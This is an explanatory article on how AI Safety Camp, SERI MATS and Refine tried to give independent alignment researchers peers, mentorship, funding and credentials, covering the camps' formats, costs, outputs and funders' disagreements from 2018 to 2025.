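# AI Safety Camp, SERI MATS and Refine as support for independent alignment researchers

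## What did people working alone on AI alignment lack?

AI alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Independent researchers do this outside any university, company or institute, usually on short grants or savings. Between 2018 and 2022, three programs started for independent researchers and people hoping to enter the field. AI Safety Camp put newcomers into small project teams, SERI MATS paired them with established researchers, and Refine tried to help a few people build their own research agendas. A research agenda is a connected set of questions and methods that a researcher pursues over years.

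Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also gave grants, used a slightly wider definition. In *Funding for alignment research*, Christiano (2017) defined alignment as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests", and considered the most important danger to be AI with irreversible, unintended effects on the course of society. The call for applications listed open questions, two of which need different kinds of work. One is how few reward labels (judgments of how well a system has done) a learning system can manage with. This is experimental work, because a researcher can train the system on fewer labels and measure what happens. The other is whether someone with unlimited time and perfect knowledge of how a human behaves could work out even approximately what that human wants. Running a program does not settle this, so a researcher has to reason from first principles about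 what wanting is and how behavior reveals it. SERI MATS calls this kind of conceptual research "alignment theory".

In 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues described the field's needs for MATS, calling strong experimenters "Iterators", who build tight feedback loops for themselves, and conceptual thinkers "Connectors". The difference matters for anyone working alone, because an experimenter can learn from a failed run the same day, while a theorist may not discover a flaw in an argument until someone else reads it.

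### Working without an employer

Small amounts of funding for independent work were available before any of the three programs existed. Christiano planned to give out about $120,000 in 2017, at $10,000 a month for one to twelve months, and an application could be a single paragraph. Recipients could expect little oversight because he thought detailed supervision was often unhelpful for open-ended research. He also thought many people should follow a more traditional career instead of taking such funding.

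Later the usual source of funding was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, was increasingly giving grants to individuals by 2020. The arrangement worked well for John Wentworth, who left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things, and received a first grant in late 2019. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth (2021) reported expecting to earn about $90,000 that year, and said that each application took about a day to write and got a decision in about a month. Wentworth thought the field suited people working alone because nobody yet had the right way to frame its problems. The drawback was that a researcher had to explain the framing along with the results, and keep explaining it to people who used other frames.

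Most of that explaining happened on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) states that a core goal of the site was to make it easier for new people to start technical alignment research. So by 2021 a person could in principle study online, post ideas, apply for a grant and keep working from home.

### What the organizers thought was missing

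Linda Linsefors had a doctorate in theoretical physics and had studied AI safety online for about a year when she went looking for people to work alongside. AI Safety Camp grew out of that search. In a 2018 account of the first camp, which she co-wrote, she described wanting a "multiplayer solution" that would also help others in the same situation. The camp's formal proposal, *AI Safety Research Camp* (2018), which lists Linsefors among six organizers, adds that the field had few experts available to train newcomers. Beginners at a camp can keep one another company, but they will struggle to teach one another what none of them knows.

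SERI MATS belonged to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) and dropped "SERI" from its name in 2023. Its organizers believed that many potential researchers stayed out of alignment for mundane reasons rather than for lack of talent. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022) lists four: no network through which to find mentors, no peers with whom to discuss research, no financial stability, and low tolerance of risk. It gives no figures for how many people this described. The program also had an interest in believing this, because it could offer mentors, shared housing and a stipend.

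A survey from early 2021 partly supports the list. AI Safety Support, an organization that advised newcomers, asked people interested in the field what would help them, and 89 people from industry and 31 academics answered that question. According to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, the industry group cared much more than the academics about jobs, internships, fellowships and how their work would look to others. Academics worried less about funding and wanted reading lists, overviews and project ideas. Some people did face these barriers, but no single package of support would have suited everyone.

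Adam Shimi, who ran Refine at the alignment company Conjecture, identified different problems in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He argued that mentorship by established researchers narrowed how newcomers saw the alignment problem. He also thought that false entry requirements were circulating: knowing the whole literature, mastering mathematics and philosophy, or having a background in machine learning. Beginners also got almost no feedback, because the main way to get it was to ask other researchers, and beginners usually didn't know any.

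In a short post on the Alignment Forum, Shimi complained that he got no feedback "99% of the time" on work he published there, while a draft shared privately always brought some useful remarks. The percentage is an impression, not a count. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) lists about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments on the site, an average of four to five comments per post. Many posts could still have had no comments if a few had long threads, and *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks* raised the same worry about good work going unanswered.

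Shimi attributed the gap to colleagues feeling obliged to answer a private draft, whereas no particular person feels obliged to answer a public post. He admitted that he did the same. He had just spent a couple of hours on a colleague's 25-page draft, after a long time without giving decent feedback on the Forum. He also recognized that sharing private drafts was a privilege, since newcomers had nobody to send them to.

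### Five separate needs

The organizers' lists mix at least five things: company, supervision, money, credentials and a sense of permission. A program can supply one of them without the others. The experience of Richard, a programmer in Kagoshima, Japan, who posts as rmoehn, helps distinguish them. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes the four years he spent trying to become an alignment researcher.

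People working alone lacked peers at a similar stage to talk to and work beside. Richard had tried to find some by organizing a remote writing group, which began in October 2019. He later told Leong, for *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* (2021), that he was unsure how helpful it had been. Everyone in it was working on their own research, and he left the field before the group had time to become useful. In a later survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand, *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI Safety folk often or sometimes feel*, two-thirds often or sometimes felt lonely or disconnected in pursuing an AI safety career. Only 20 of the 37 were still hoping for a first job in the field, so some of those who felt this way must already have had one.

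By supervision I mean nothing grander than what Richard himself asked for.

He wished that, from early 2016, he had had a patient mentor who had time for a weekly video call and gave the relationship a structure he would not have known how to set up himself. A mentor would have been more likely than another beginner to notice that he lacked a grounding in machine learning, and in hindsight he thought this mentor should have told him to study for a year or two before attempting projects or applying for jobs.

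Independent researchers lacked reliable funding after their first grant. Christiano paid Richard for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. The results were not good enough to secure more, and the LTFF and a second fund then turned him down. AI Safety Camp accepted him for its 2020 camp in Toronto and chose his research proposal for one of the teams, but he could not find the money to live on from March to May. Shimi told Leong that initial funding was easy to get and that the field had no plan for supporting people over the long term outside the labs. In *AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses*, AI Safety Support told people who asked for decent pay and security that junior researchers generally did not get job security. Someone with a low tolerance for risk will want to know how they will pay the rent after a three-month stipend ends.

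Credentials here are anything that lets a stranger judge that a person can do the work. A doctorate was not formally required. Wentworth, summarizing a model from one of the LTFF's managers, listed three usual routes to a grant: an application that shows a grasp of the problem, a reference from someone the managers trust, or public writing that shows the same grasp. He expected most newcomers to rely on public writing, but warned that experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising, and advised writing to them directly. JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support told Leong that some people are capable but "unassessably so". A rejection could also be misleading, as one researcher described in a comment under *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*: a failed LTFF application circulated among other funders and brought an offer from one of them a few months later.

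Aird (2021), in *What's wrong with the EA-aligned research pipeline?*, suggested that some people never try independent research because they don't feel they have "permission" to start. Aird was writing about research across effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and acknowledged not having run interviews or surveys to check. Toon, who had worked on RAISE, a defunct online course in AI safety, told Leong something similar. Toon felt well placed to try alignment research but would not, for fear of wasting six months. Toon said such people needed encouragement, direction and a way to pay their bills in the meantime.

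These needs depended on one another. Richard drew a diagram of loops in which funding buys time, time produces results and relationships, and those bring in funding. He thought more money would have unblocked every loop, and told Leong that money was the biggest barrier. His own history makes that doubtful. He was paid for nine months and spent part of that time studying basics he wished he had learned years earlier, so he lacked direction as much as income. This is only one case, and he blamed only himself. Linsefors, who had begun interviewing early-career researchers, guessed in a reply to his post that most people in his situation would also quit after a few years unless someone built better support.

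### Why supervision was hard to find

When the first camp's organizers emailed senior researchers asking them to advise the teams, many replied slowly. According to the proposal, informal enquiries had suggested that experts would give one or two sessions of several hours when a project was taking shape, and similar time at the end, but that ongoing commitments would be harder to get. Aird likewise thought many senior people would happily take one or two half-hour calls with a beginner. So people working alone lacked advisers who would come back every week, which is what Richard had wanted.

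The field was small, so the shortage of mentors is unsurprising. One of Leong's anonymous interviewees guessed that about 200 people worked on alignment, and another said that few of them could both do research and manage researchers, a combination that takes time to learn. Shimi called conceptual researchers a "scarce resource", and the SERI MATS organizers named mentor time as their limiting constraint.

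The problem has persisted despite growth. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025 and again found a major shortage of senior people able to supervise others. MATS has a stake in this finding, since it trains juniors and asked for donations in the same report, but it fits what the camp's organizers encountered seven years earlier. Meanwhile, applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

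### The three programs, 2018 to 2022

- April 2018: Volunteers, Linsefors among them, ran the first AI Safety Camp on Gran Canaria for €11,572. The donors were the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, an alignment nonprofit), Greg Colbourn, and Lotta and Claes Linsefors.
- Late 2021: Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, mentored the first SERI MATS group, which started with 14 people. SERI handled the interviews and logistics.
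- June to September 2022: SERI ran a second round with several mentors, ending with eight weeks in Berkeley. Scholars who completed it could receive $22,000 in all, plus expenses. The organizers' announcement named no donor; the program's more recent funders include Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy.
- August to October 2022: Shimi ran Refine's first cohort, initially in France and then at Conjecture's offices in London, with money from the LTFF. Linsefors was one of its five participants.

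## How did the first AI Safety Camp work, and what came of it?

In November 2017 Linda Linsefors went to the Effective Altruism Global conference in London to look for people to do alignment research with. She tried out ideas in the corridors and left with a vague plan to rent a venue and invite others to attempt research together. Tom McGrath, a mathematics doctoral student at Imperial College, overheard her talking about the plan and wanted to take it further. While couchsurfing, Linsefors met Remmelt Ellen, the operations manager of Effective Altruism Netherlands, and they set up a Facebook group and a form for registering interest. Nandi Schoots, a data scientist, and David Kristoffersson, who had managed software projects at Ericsson, found the group and joined the first organizers' call. Linsefors and her co-author recalled that the core team came together within a week. When a commenter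 later called Ellen the camp's founder, he replied that he was at best a co-founder and that Linsefors deserved the credit for starting it.

The organizers were volunteers in several countries, and some were still trying to get into the field. They could book a venue and interview applicants but could not supervise five research projects, so they had to design the camp to work with very little help from experts.

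### What the organizers proposed

*AI Safety Research Camp*, a plan published in early February 2018, gave the camp four aims: to start people on research that could lead to published papers, to make good use of the few experts available, to give interested people a clear path to becoming active researchers, and to test whether a camp could speed up the growth of a field that was short of people. The organizers did not aim to persuade anyone that alignment mattered, because they wanted participants who already thought so.

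The organizers planned to try out the format with a small group in Gran Canaria, in Spain's Canary Islands, in April. The full camp would follow in July or August, probably in Britain, after several months of online work at five to ten hours a week. As late as February, one organizer was telling people on LessWrong to expect a British camp at the end of July.

The organizers thought that choosing poor research questions was one of the most likely ways the camp could fail. A team of near-strangers with a few months needed a question that was tractable, close to existing work and easy to divide among several people. The organizers admitted that this favored small extensions of earlier research over new approaches. They accepted this because they were partly trying to train researchers, who could take bigger risks later.

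To show how it might go, they described an imaginary team working on interruptibility, or how to build an AI system that lets people interrupt it. The team tests its ideas in a gridworld, a simple game on a grid of squares where researchers can watch an artificial agent for unsafe behavior. Advisers reject unworkable ideas, an engineer at DeepMind offers tips, and a workshop at a leading machine learning conference accepts the team's paper.

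Their actual predictions were more modest. They expected three of five teams to leave the camp with initial results and a first draft that advisers found promising. They hoped that within six months the wider research community would consider at least three drafts promising, and that within a year at least three participants would have funding or a research job in AI safety or strategy.

### How the pilot became the full camp

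For the pilot, Greg Colbourn had booked an apartment for 12 people, but 32 applied, and the organizers thought most of the applications were good. They booked an entire hostel instead and moved the event from summer to April, which gave them three months less to plan.

| | Plan for the summer | What happened in April |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 20 | 21 |
| Online preparation | Several months | About six weeks |
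| Time together | Two weeks | Ten days |
| Expert advice | An experienced researcher for each team | Teams contacted advisers whom the organizers had found |

The shorter preparation probably mattered most. The organizers had planned for participants to read and explore online, part-time, and to save their time together for the intensive work of finishing a project. Six weeks at five to ten hours a week gives each person 30 to 60 hours, which is not much time to learn a topic and settle on a question with people they have never met.

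### How people found a team

The organizers invited all 32 applicants to an interview call and accepted 25, four of whom could not come. Because they accepted more than three-quarters of applicants, a funder could not have learned much about a participant's ability from their acceptance. The camp might still have given participants company and a first piece of work to show.

Participants then wrote down the topics they wanted to work on. Over a series of calls, the organizers helped them form five teams around the most popular topics, with each person joining one team. The topics on offer ranged from policy and human values to machine learning safety and agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal artificial agent would reason and make decisions.

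During the six weeks of preparation, the teams talked over calls and Slack, and occasionally met in person. They could use the time as they liked. Some divided up the reading, while others wrote research proposals and got comments on them from senior researchers, including Victoria Krakovna, Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans.

### Ten days of shared work

The participants arrived on the first day and spent the second and third on research. On the fourth, they presented their ideas to one another and took half a day off. They took the seventh day off, returned to research on the eighth, and gave their final presentations on the tenth. In each of three stretches, the organizers gradually raised the workload and then lowered it, hoping that teams could work hard without burning out.

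On the fifth and sixth days they ran sessions to help teams that were stuck. In "team debugging" a team looked for whatever was slowing it down. In "research ducking" one person explained a problem aloud to a partner, as programmers sometimes explain a bug to a rubber duck. In "Hamming circles" people from different teams took turns discussing their biggest obstacles. A few participants said the sessions were surprisingly useful.

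The ducking and Hamming circles were held at the wrong time of day. Only the second, third and eighth days were devoted entirely to team research, and these sessions took up daylight hours on two of the other days. The organizers concluded that future camps should hold them in the evening and make them optional.

Two people who had mentored at workshops of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, were there to help with personal or team difficulties. Participants got along well, so the mentors held only a handful of one-to-one conversations. Participants filled gaps in the program by writing plans on a blackboard in the dining room, such as morning yoga, a mountain hike and a talk on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. The organizers recommended that other research events leave room for participants to plan their own activities.

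Nobody taught at the camp. The organizers expected each team to have the necessary knowledge between its members, though any one person could lack research experience or important facts. The Human-aligned AI Summer School, held in Prague that August, was more conventional. One student counted about 15 hours of talks, on subjects such as how an AI system might learn what people value from their behavior. Krakovna lectured on how to stop AI systems from causing side effects. A lecture lets a whole room learn from an expert, but it doesn't require anyone to try research, as the camp did. Camp participants heard from an expert only if one answered their emails.

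### What it cost

The camp cost €11,572 for 21 participants, or about €551 per participant (€55 a day each). Donors had given €13,614, and the organizers passed the unspent money on to a Czech group for the next camp.

The €551 that donors paid per participant in 2018 excludes some items that the organizers paid for themselves and all of their labor, which was considerable. Employing just one organizer for four months at, say, €2,500 a month would have nearly doubled the total cost, so a program with salaried staff could not have matched that figure.

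### Did the camp meet its goals?

Linsefors and her co-author measured the camp against two goals: at least three draft papers that the research community considered promising, and at least three participants with funding or a research role within a year. These were the last two of the three predictions in the February plan. They dropped the other prediction, that three teams would have a promising draft by the last day, and removed the six-month deadline for the papers. Both changes made it easier to call the camp a success, though it also had three months less preparation time than planned.

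They reported that the camp had met its funding goal in less than a month, citing money Paul Christiano had given to the team working on bounded rationality, which concerns how agents with limited time and computing power make decisions. This met the goal if the money covered at least three members. The goal was a low bar, however, because a grant supported people for some months but did not make them established researchers. Richard, the programmer in Kagoshima, also had money from Christiano and still left the field.

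It is harder to tell whether the camp met its goal for papers. At the time, one team, called Safe AF, was writing a paper. Another had built a gridworld for studying side effects, written a blog post about it, and was preparing to add its code to DeepMind's public collection. This second project was close to the one the organizers had imagined in their plan, but without the conference workshop.

The Safe AF paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, appeared more than three years later at NeurIPS 2021, one of the main machine learning conferences. It examines what happens when a system learns by trial and error in a world that reacts to its general way of behaving as well as to its individual actions. In the paper's example, other drivers learn that a certain make of self-driving car never takes risks, so they cut in front of it more often.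 Being known as careful therefore has a disadvantage that no single careful maneuver would show.

The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. An agent can take either one closed box or both that box and a second one. Someone who can predict the agent's policy has already filled the closed box, but only if they expect the agent to leave the second one alone. In the paper's version, let *p* be the probability that the agent takes one box. The average reward is 10*p* for taking one box and 5 + 10*p* for taking both, so taking both gives 5 more whatever *p* is. But the agent's average reward overall is 5 + 5*p*, which is highest when it always takes one box and gets 10.

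A system that learns by comparing the value of its actions cannot settle there. Bell and colleagues proved that such a learner can only settle on a "ratifiable" policy, one whose actions are the best available given that the agent follows that policy. The only ratifiable policy in this problem is always to take both boxes, which earns 5. They also proved that in some environments the learner never settles on any policy.

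This was serious work, and the camp contributed to it. Bell and colleagues thanked the camp's funders and organizers for supporting the project, along with the Foundational Research Institute. The paper lists Linsefors as an independent researcher, and her three co-authors were by then at the Alan Turing Institute, Duke and Oxford. She had gone to London looking for people to do research with, and she found them. She was also an organizer, so her team was not typical.

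The camp's goal was three promising draft papers within six months, and it produced one good paper. Ellen has pointed critics to an overview of about 50 research outputs from past camps and asked them to count forum posts as well as peer-reviewed papers. The organizers' running list of outputs has three entries from Gran Canaria: the NeurIPS paper, the gridworld project, and a blog post on influencing how benevolent, intelligent and powerful people are. One of the people behind the post estimated that about a quarter of the work on it was done as part of the camp. It would be generous to count all three as promising draft papers. The list depends on people sending in their work, and some drafts may have circulated privately, but on the public record the camp did not meet its goal, either within six months or later.

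### What participants reported

Of the 21 participants, at least two changed their career plans toward AI safety, and eight more said they had gained motivation or confidence in doing research. The organizers pointed out that many of the rest had made up their minds before they came or were already junior researchers, so the camp had less to change.

The organizers published this account within weeks of the camp, so they could accurately record what it cost, who came and how people felt, but not whether newly confident participants would still be doing research a year later. Nobody had compared participants with the applicants who stayed at home, so the numbers do not measure the camp's counterfactual effect, the difference between what participants did and what they would have done without it. People willing to fly to an island for ten days of unpaid research would probably have tried the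 field anyway. The organizers also had a reason to sound encouraging, since they ended the account by asking for applicants, advisers and donors for the next camps.

A year later, Oliver Habryka, an outsider who helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund, gave a cooler opinion. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report includes Habryka's explanation of why it was giving $25,000 toward a third camp, near Madrid. Habryka had heard broadly good things from people who had attended, but was not sure of having seen any significant positive outcomes from the earlier camps, and said this might be due to having few contacts in Europe. Habryka's main worry was conflict between people at the camp, which reviews from past participants suggested had hurt many of them. Habryka thought a serious conflict was the most likely way for the grant to do real damage.

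That seems inconsistent with the account from Gran Canaria, where the two mentors had so little to do. At least some of the conflict arose at the second camp, held in the Czech countryside in October 2018. Of the 21 people who filled out its feedback form, seven described trouble with someone else, such as a teammate who was often absent or another who made every discussion a chore. Even so, 17 of the 21 rated their own team four or five out of five, and the average score for the camp was 4.76. These ratings, given on the last day, are little evidence of how the research went. One participant expected a week there to yield results that a team could present but not publish, and another wanted teams to make some enforceable commitment to publish soon afterwards.

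### What went wrong

The organizers acknowledged that, because they planned in a hurry, they sent out documents too early and spent too little time comparing venues. They collected their lessons in a 14-page internal document.

Recruiting advisers was also hard, because many senior researchers were slow to answer emails. If the organizers waited until the teams had chosen topics, the replies might come too late to be useful, but if they wrote earlier, many of the people they asked would know little about those topics. With three months less to plan, they never worked out a clear strategy and left the teams to approach advisers themselves. The next organizers had more time, which evidently helped some teams. One team at the second camp got detailed comments from three advisers, but a participant on another team complained that, after the interview, they had expected more support from senior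 researchers.

The organizers accepted applicants on condition that they find a team, which left applicants unsure whether they had a place. The organizers tried to settle people, teams and topics all at once, rather than forming teams first and choosing people to fit them, or fixing the topics and letting people pick. It worked out, but one team of five had a topic too small for five people and split into two groups. From then on, the organizers recommended a maximum of four people per team.

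At the second camp, 14 of the 20 people who answered thought four was the ideal team size. But participants rated the process of finding research topics only 3.19 out of five and the preparation phase 3.33, their lowest ratings for any main stage of the camp. More of them found the preparation too light than too intense. One complained that many topics described an interesting area without saying what the team wanted to find out, and suggested that nobody should join a team until it had a research question. Others asked for regular check-ins or small compulsory deadlines. An experienced supervisor would normally provide a research question, check-ins and deadlines, but beginners at the camp had to provide them for one another.

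By the end, most of the original organizers were exhausted and did not intend to lead another camp soon. Some of the Gran Canaria participants took over and ran the second camp with a Czech effective altruism group.

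## How did AI Safety Camp change, and why did funders disagree about it?

Teams at the second camp picked vague topics and then struggled to find help with them. Over the next few years the organizers let established researchers choose the topics, and later anyone who could write a workable plan. The camp grew from 27 participants to more than 150, but it lost the support of the LTFF, whose evaluator thought the newer projects were weak.

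AI Safety Camp's published figures for each edition list 12 teams among 22 participants in 2021, but *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* describes only six teams, which is more plausible. For 2024, the organizers first counted 130 participants on 26 projects, while *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* gives a final count of 159. The seventh edition, a ten-day retreat near Prague in October 2022, had no open call; the organizers invited 12 researchers, and 11 came.

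| Edition | Time and place | Who proposed the projects | Who guided the teams | Participants | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | October 2018, near Prague | Participants | Occasional outside advisers | 27 | 10 |
| 3 | April–May 2019, Madrid | Participants | Occasional outside advisers | 28 | 9 |
| 4 | May 2020, online | Participants | Occasional mentors | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | January–May 2021, online | Participants | Occasional mentors | 22 | 6 |
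| 6 | January–June 2022, online | Established researchers | The same researchers | 45 | 13 |
| 8 | January–June 2023, online | Research leads | Research leads | 65, plus 14 leads | 16 |
| 9 | January–April 2024, online | Research leads | Research leads | 130 | 26 |
| 10 | January–April 2025, online | Research leads | Research leads | 156, plus 31 leads | 31 |

### Teams that chose their own topics

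Ellen considers the camps of 2019 and 2020 the weakest. He was burned out during the Madrid camp, which the organizers ran in hotel rooms, and one experienced researcher called it "on the edge of fundable". But the badly organized camp still brought together a team that modeled cooperation and later received $240,000 in grants.

The organizers planned to hold the 2020 camp in Toronto but moved it online when the pandemic began. It cost $465 per participant, and the $28,852 left over was more than enough to pay for the 2021 camp. Average satisfaction fell from 4.46 out of five in Madrid to 3.83, though the organizers had reworded the question. In 2021 they spread the work over about four months instead of ten days, and satisfaction rose to 4.16.

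In early 2022 an independent alignment researcher reviewed the camp by interviewing a sample of past participants and mentors. The reviewer had expected the camp to be useful mainly for letting participants show their ability, but afterwards attributed 35% of its value to participants finding out whether research suited them, 30% to showing their ability and only 15% to the research itself. These percentages are one person's impressions, and the reviewer did not give the sample size. Linsefors came across the review much later and said it fitted her own view very well.

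Most participants had spent a year or more thinking about alignment and had useful skills, often in machine learning, but little research experience. The reviewer guessed that only 10–20% of such people had the time and motivation to apply, and so estimated that there were more than 2,000 of them. But 229 people applied in 2022, which implies a total of about 2,300 if 10% applied and only about 1,150 if 20% did.

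The reviewer was surprised by how little participants had gained from mentors. Most mentors did not put in many hours, so they only gave occasional advice and proofread the final report, while the team made its own decisions. The reviewer also thought a short camp of fixed length suited engineering-like projects better than conceptual research, which involves more floundering and takes an unpredictable amount of time. Shimi, who had been through the camp, started Refine partly to fill that gap.

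### Projects from established researchers

For the 2022 camp, the organizers, who by then included Shimi, had mentors propose the projects. Applications rose from 39 to 229. The average rating for mentoring and feedback rose from 3.58 to 4.11, but only 19 of the 45 participants filled out the form, compared with 18 of 22 the year before.

Lucius Bushnaq joined a team studying modularity, or how far a neural network divides into separate parts. The LTFF gave the project $125,000 after the camp, and Bushnaq continued the work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. Bushnaq thinks that without the camp, finding a job in the field would probably have taken at least another year and might never have happened.

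The independent reviewer, who had not interviewed anyone from this edition, expected the mentors to choose better topics but wondered whether teams would care as much about someone else's idea. The format also needed established researchers with time to spare, just as SERI MATS was starting to recruit from the same small group.

### How the research-lead model works

Linsefors came back to help run the 2023 camp, which replaced mentors with research leads. A research lead proposes a project and works on it with a team, and does not need experience as a mentor. "We want you to suggest the projects!" the organizers wrote in *Apply to lead a project during the next virtual AI Safety Camp*, their call for the 2024 edition. The yearly cycle has five steps:

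1. In September anyone with an idea and some research experience can apply to lead a project. *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp*, the call for 2026, accepts a year of a doctorate, a research internship in AI safety or an earlier camp as enough experience. The idea need not be original, but the applicant has to understand it and know why it matters.
2. In October the applicant improves a written project plan with comments from the organizers, who promised everyone applying on time for 2026 at least one call. They judge the revised plan and ignore the first draft.
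3. In November the organizers publish the accepted plans, and people apply to join the projects they like.
4. In December the leads interview applicants and choose their own teams. The organizers used to do this themselves. They found it the most time-consuming part of running a camp, and often could not tell who would suit a project.
5. From mid-January to mid-April the team works together online. The lead has to take part in the research and spend at least ten hours a week on it.

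Linsefors defended this model in early 2024, when critics compared the camp unfavorably with MATS. She recommended MATS to anyone who could get in, but said it draws on a small pool of well-known mentors and leaves out dozens of people who could supervise and hundreds who deserve supervision. She argued that planning and leading one project is much easier than mentoring someone in general. Project leads also work alongside their teams, which takes more of their time but makes up for much of their inexperience. In return, they get help with a project they care about.

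The camp grew under this model, from 65 team members in 2023 to 156 in 2025. It no longer needed busy experts to supervise teams for months, but the organizers now had to read and improve every plan before the project began. This feedback required broad knowledge of the field, and the organizers have described it as their biggest bottleneck.

A team also depends heavily on its lead. In 2023 the lead of an 11-person team fell ill at the start and often had other commitments, so the members ran six smaller projects among themselves.

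Participants' average likelihood of recommending the camp fell from 8.68 out of ten in 2022 to 7.56 in 2023, when the new format began, then rose to 8.30 in 2024. Their satisfaction with their own productivity stayed between 3.3 and 3.6 out of five at every online camp from 2020 to 2024, regardless of who chose the topics. Their average willingness to ask someone on another team for help fell from 3.28 in 2020 to 2.50 in 2024. The larger camp still gave people who worked alone a team, but less support from outside it.

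### A team that drafted safety standards

At the 2023 camp, Koen Holtman led a project on the European Union's AI Act, which was then a draft. The Act would require makers of high-risk AI systems to manage certain risks, but it left the details to technical standards that a European committee was writing. Holtman was an active member of that committee and recruited seven people to help draft text for it.

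The team searched academic work for useful ideas about AI risk and rewrote them in the form a standard requires. Most of the text covered how developers should analyze and manage the risks of general-purpose AI models. Holtman and the outside collaborators who also sat on the committee could then propose the drafts for inclusion.

The project grew into an organization called AI Standards Lab. According to AI Safety Camp's appeal for its eleventh edition, the work later received $594,000 in grants. Ariel Gil, who was on the team, thinks the European standards would have been much weaker without it, and that getting a full-time job in the field would have taken at least another year. Gil now works at the Lab, and so has an obvious interest in the first claim.

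This is close to the best case for the research-lead model. Holtman had specialist knowledge and could pass the team's drafts to the people writing the standards. Most leads cannot offer a team of beginners anything like that.

### The frozen money

In 2021 the camp's finances were healthy. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report includes $85,000 for an online camp and an in-person one, and another $35,000 came from elsewhere. The organizers then received grants from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. The camp froze $255,000 in case FTX's creditors could reclaim it, and the researchers at the October 2022 retreat never received their promised stipends.

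By June 2023 the organizers had frozen a year's salary for three staff. Their operations coordinator had to leave, and Linsefors and Ellen ran the 2024 camp as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), but only for participants' stipends.

In early 2024 they warned that the current camp might be the last. They asked for at least $28,000, and said that $58,000 would fund a minimal version of the next camp and $313,000 a full one with stipends. The appeal raised about $65,500. Later that year Ellen reported that they had found enough money to cover back pay and the salaries for the 2025 camp.

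The camp's published costs leave out the organizers' salaries, as they did for the Gran Canaria camp. The 2024 figure of $770 per participant is almost entirely stipends. The full budget was $313,000 for an expected 160 or so people, about $1,960 each. That is still less than a tenth of the stipend a SERI MATS scholar could receive in 2022.

### Were the later projects worse?

Habryka, who had written up the LTFF's 2019 grant to the camp, recommended against a later one and explained why in early 2024. The new format gave research leads more responsibility, so Habryka looked directly at the leads and their projects, and was unenthusiastic about nearly all of them. Habryka thought the leads were much weaker than in past years, and so did not trust the camp's earlier record as a guide. Funding only the promising teams was an option, but there were too few of them.

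A funder has good reason to be wary of relying on a program's track record when the program changes who leads its research. But Habryka was judging plans, before anyone knew what the teams would produce. Habryka's opinion may also have affected both the LTFF's and SFF's decisions, since the organizers said the same person had evaluated the camp for both.

Linsefors replied under the AI Safety Camp appeal that this was one person's opinion, and that researchers disagree widely about which projects are useful. The camp accepts any project that meets a minimum standard and is strictest about ones that might do harm, so she expected most experts to dislike many of the projects. She thought many people would learn more from even a mediocre project than on their own. If the independent reviewer was right that the research accounts for only about 15% of the camp's value, weak projects matter less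 than Habryka supposed.

But newcomers may find it hard to tell which projects are weak. Linsefors says participants are adults who can read a plan and decide for themselves. Leong, who had taken part in 2020 and later led a project, gave money to the camp but thought this was too much to expect of newcomers. Leong wanted the organizers to insist on a strong explanation of how each project would help. Linsefors replied that they already required one that made sense. At least one participant regretted joining and told Linsefors they would have done better to spend the time learning something else.

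### Too few papers?

Another critic counted the papers on the camp's fundraising page in early 2024. Only two dated from 2022 or later, and neither had appeared at a top conference. Bushnaq replied that the page listed just eight papers, so the rate had hardly fallen. But the number of papers per participant had fallen. Six papers came from the first five editions and two from the next three, though each group of editions had about 120 participants, leaving out research leads.

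However, the later participants had had less time to publish, and the paper on Newcomblike environments took more than three years to come out. The camp's list has since gained a 2024 paper on protecting AI models against harmful retraining. Most participants at the later camps also worked part-time. The critic estimated that one 2023 team had spent 24 person-weeks on a forum post of middling quality. A team member put it at 12 to 15 weeks, much of it spent learning the subject.

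Ellen said he would be concerned if papers, grants and jobs had fallen relative to the size of the camp. Grants did not fall, as projects from the first five editions received about $324,000 and projects from the next three received just over $1 million. Most of the later money went to two projects: the one on European standards, and Ellen's own work on whether anyone can control advanced AI, which received $305,000.

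### Ellen's views on alignment

After several years of study, Ellen concluded that nobody can make artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of what people can, safe enough to build. For the 2024 camp, he oversaw the projects that aimed to stop or slow down AI development, and Linsefors oversaw the rest. Linsefors thinks alignment is probably possible but needs more time, so she supports both kinds of work.

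Some critics considered Ellen's technical arguments unsound and doubted that he could recognize good research. One prospective donor said they would have considered covering the camp's shortfall if not for his role. Some people also reportedly hesitated to apply because of him. Ellen agreed that some of the writing he had shared was too unpolished, but objected that many people dismissed the argument without working through it.

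Ellen's views did not necessarily shape what participants worked on. Only about five projects at each of the 2024 and 2025 camps aimed to stop or pause AI, and roughly five times as many had other aims. Each organizer can accept projects without the others' agreement, but Linsefors said Ellen had not accepted any that she would have turned down. Once a project begins, its lead runs it. Bushnaq argued with Ellen about control in 2022 and thought he was wrong, but still found that year's camp excellent and later gave AI Safety Camp €5,000.

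Ellen was also the only organizer who had stayed with the camp throughout. Linsefors estimated that without someone so committed, the camp would have about a 50% chance of closing each year.

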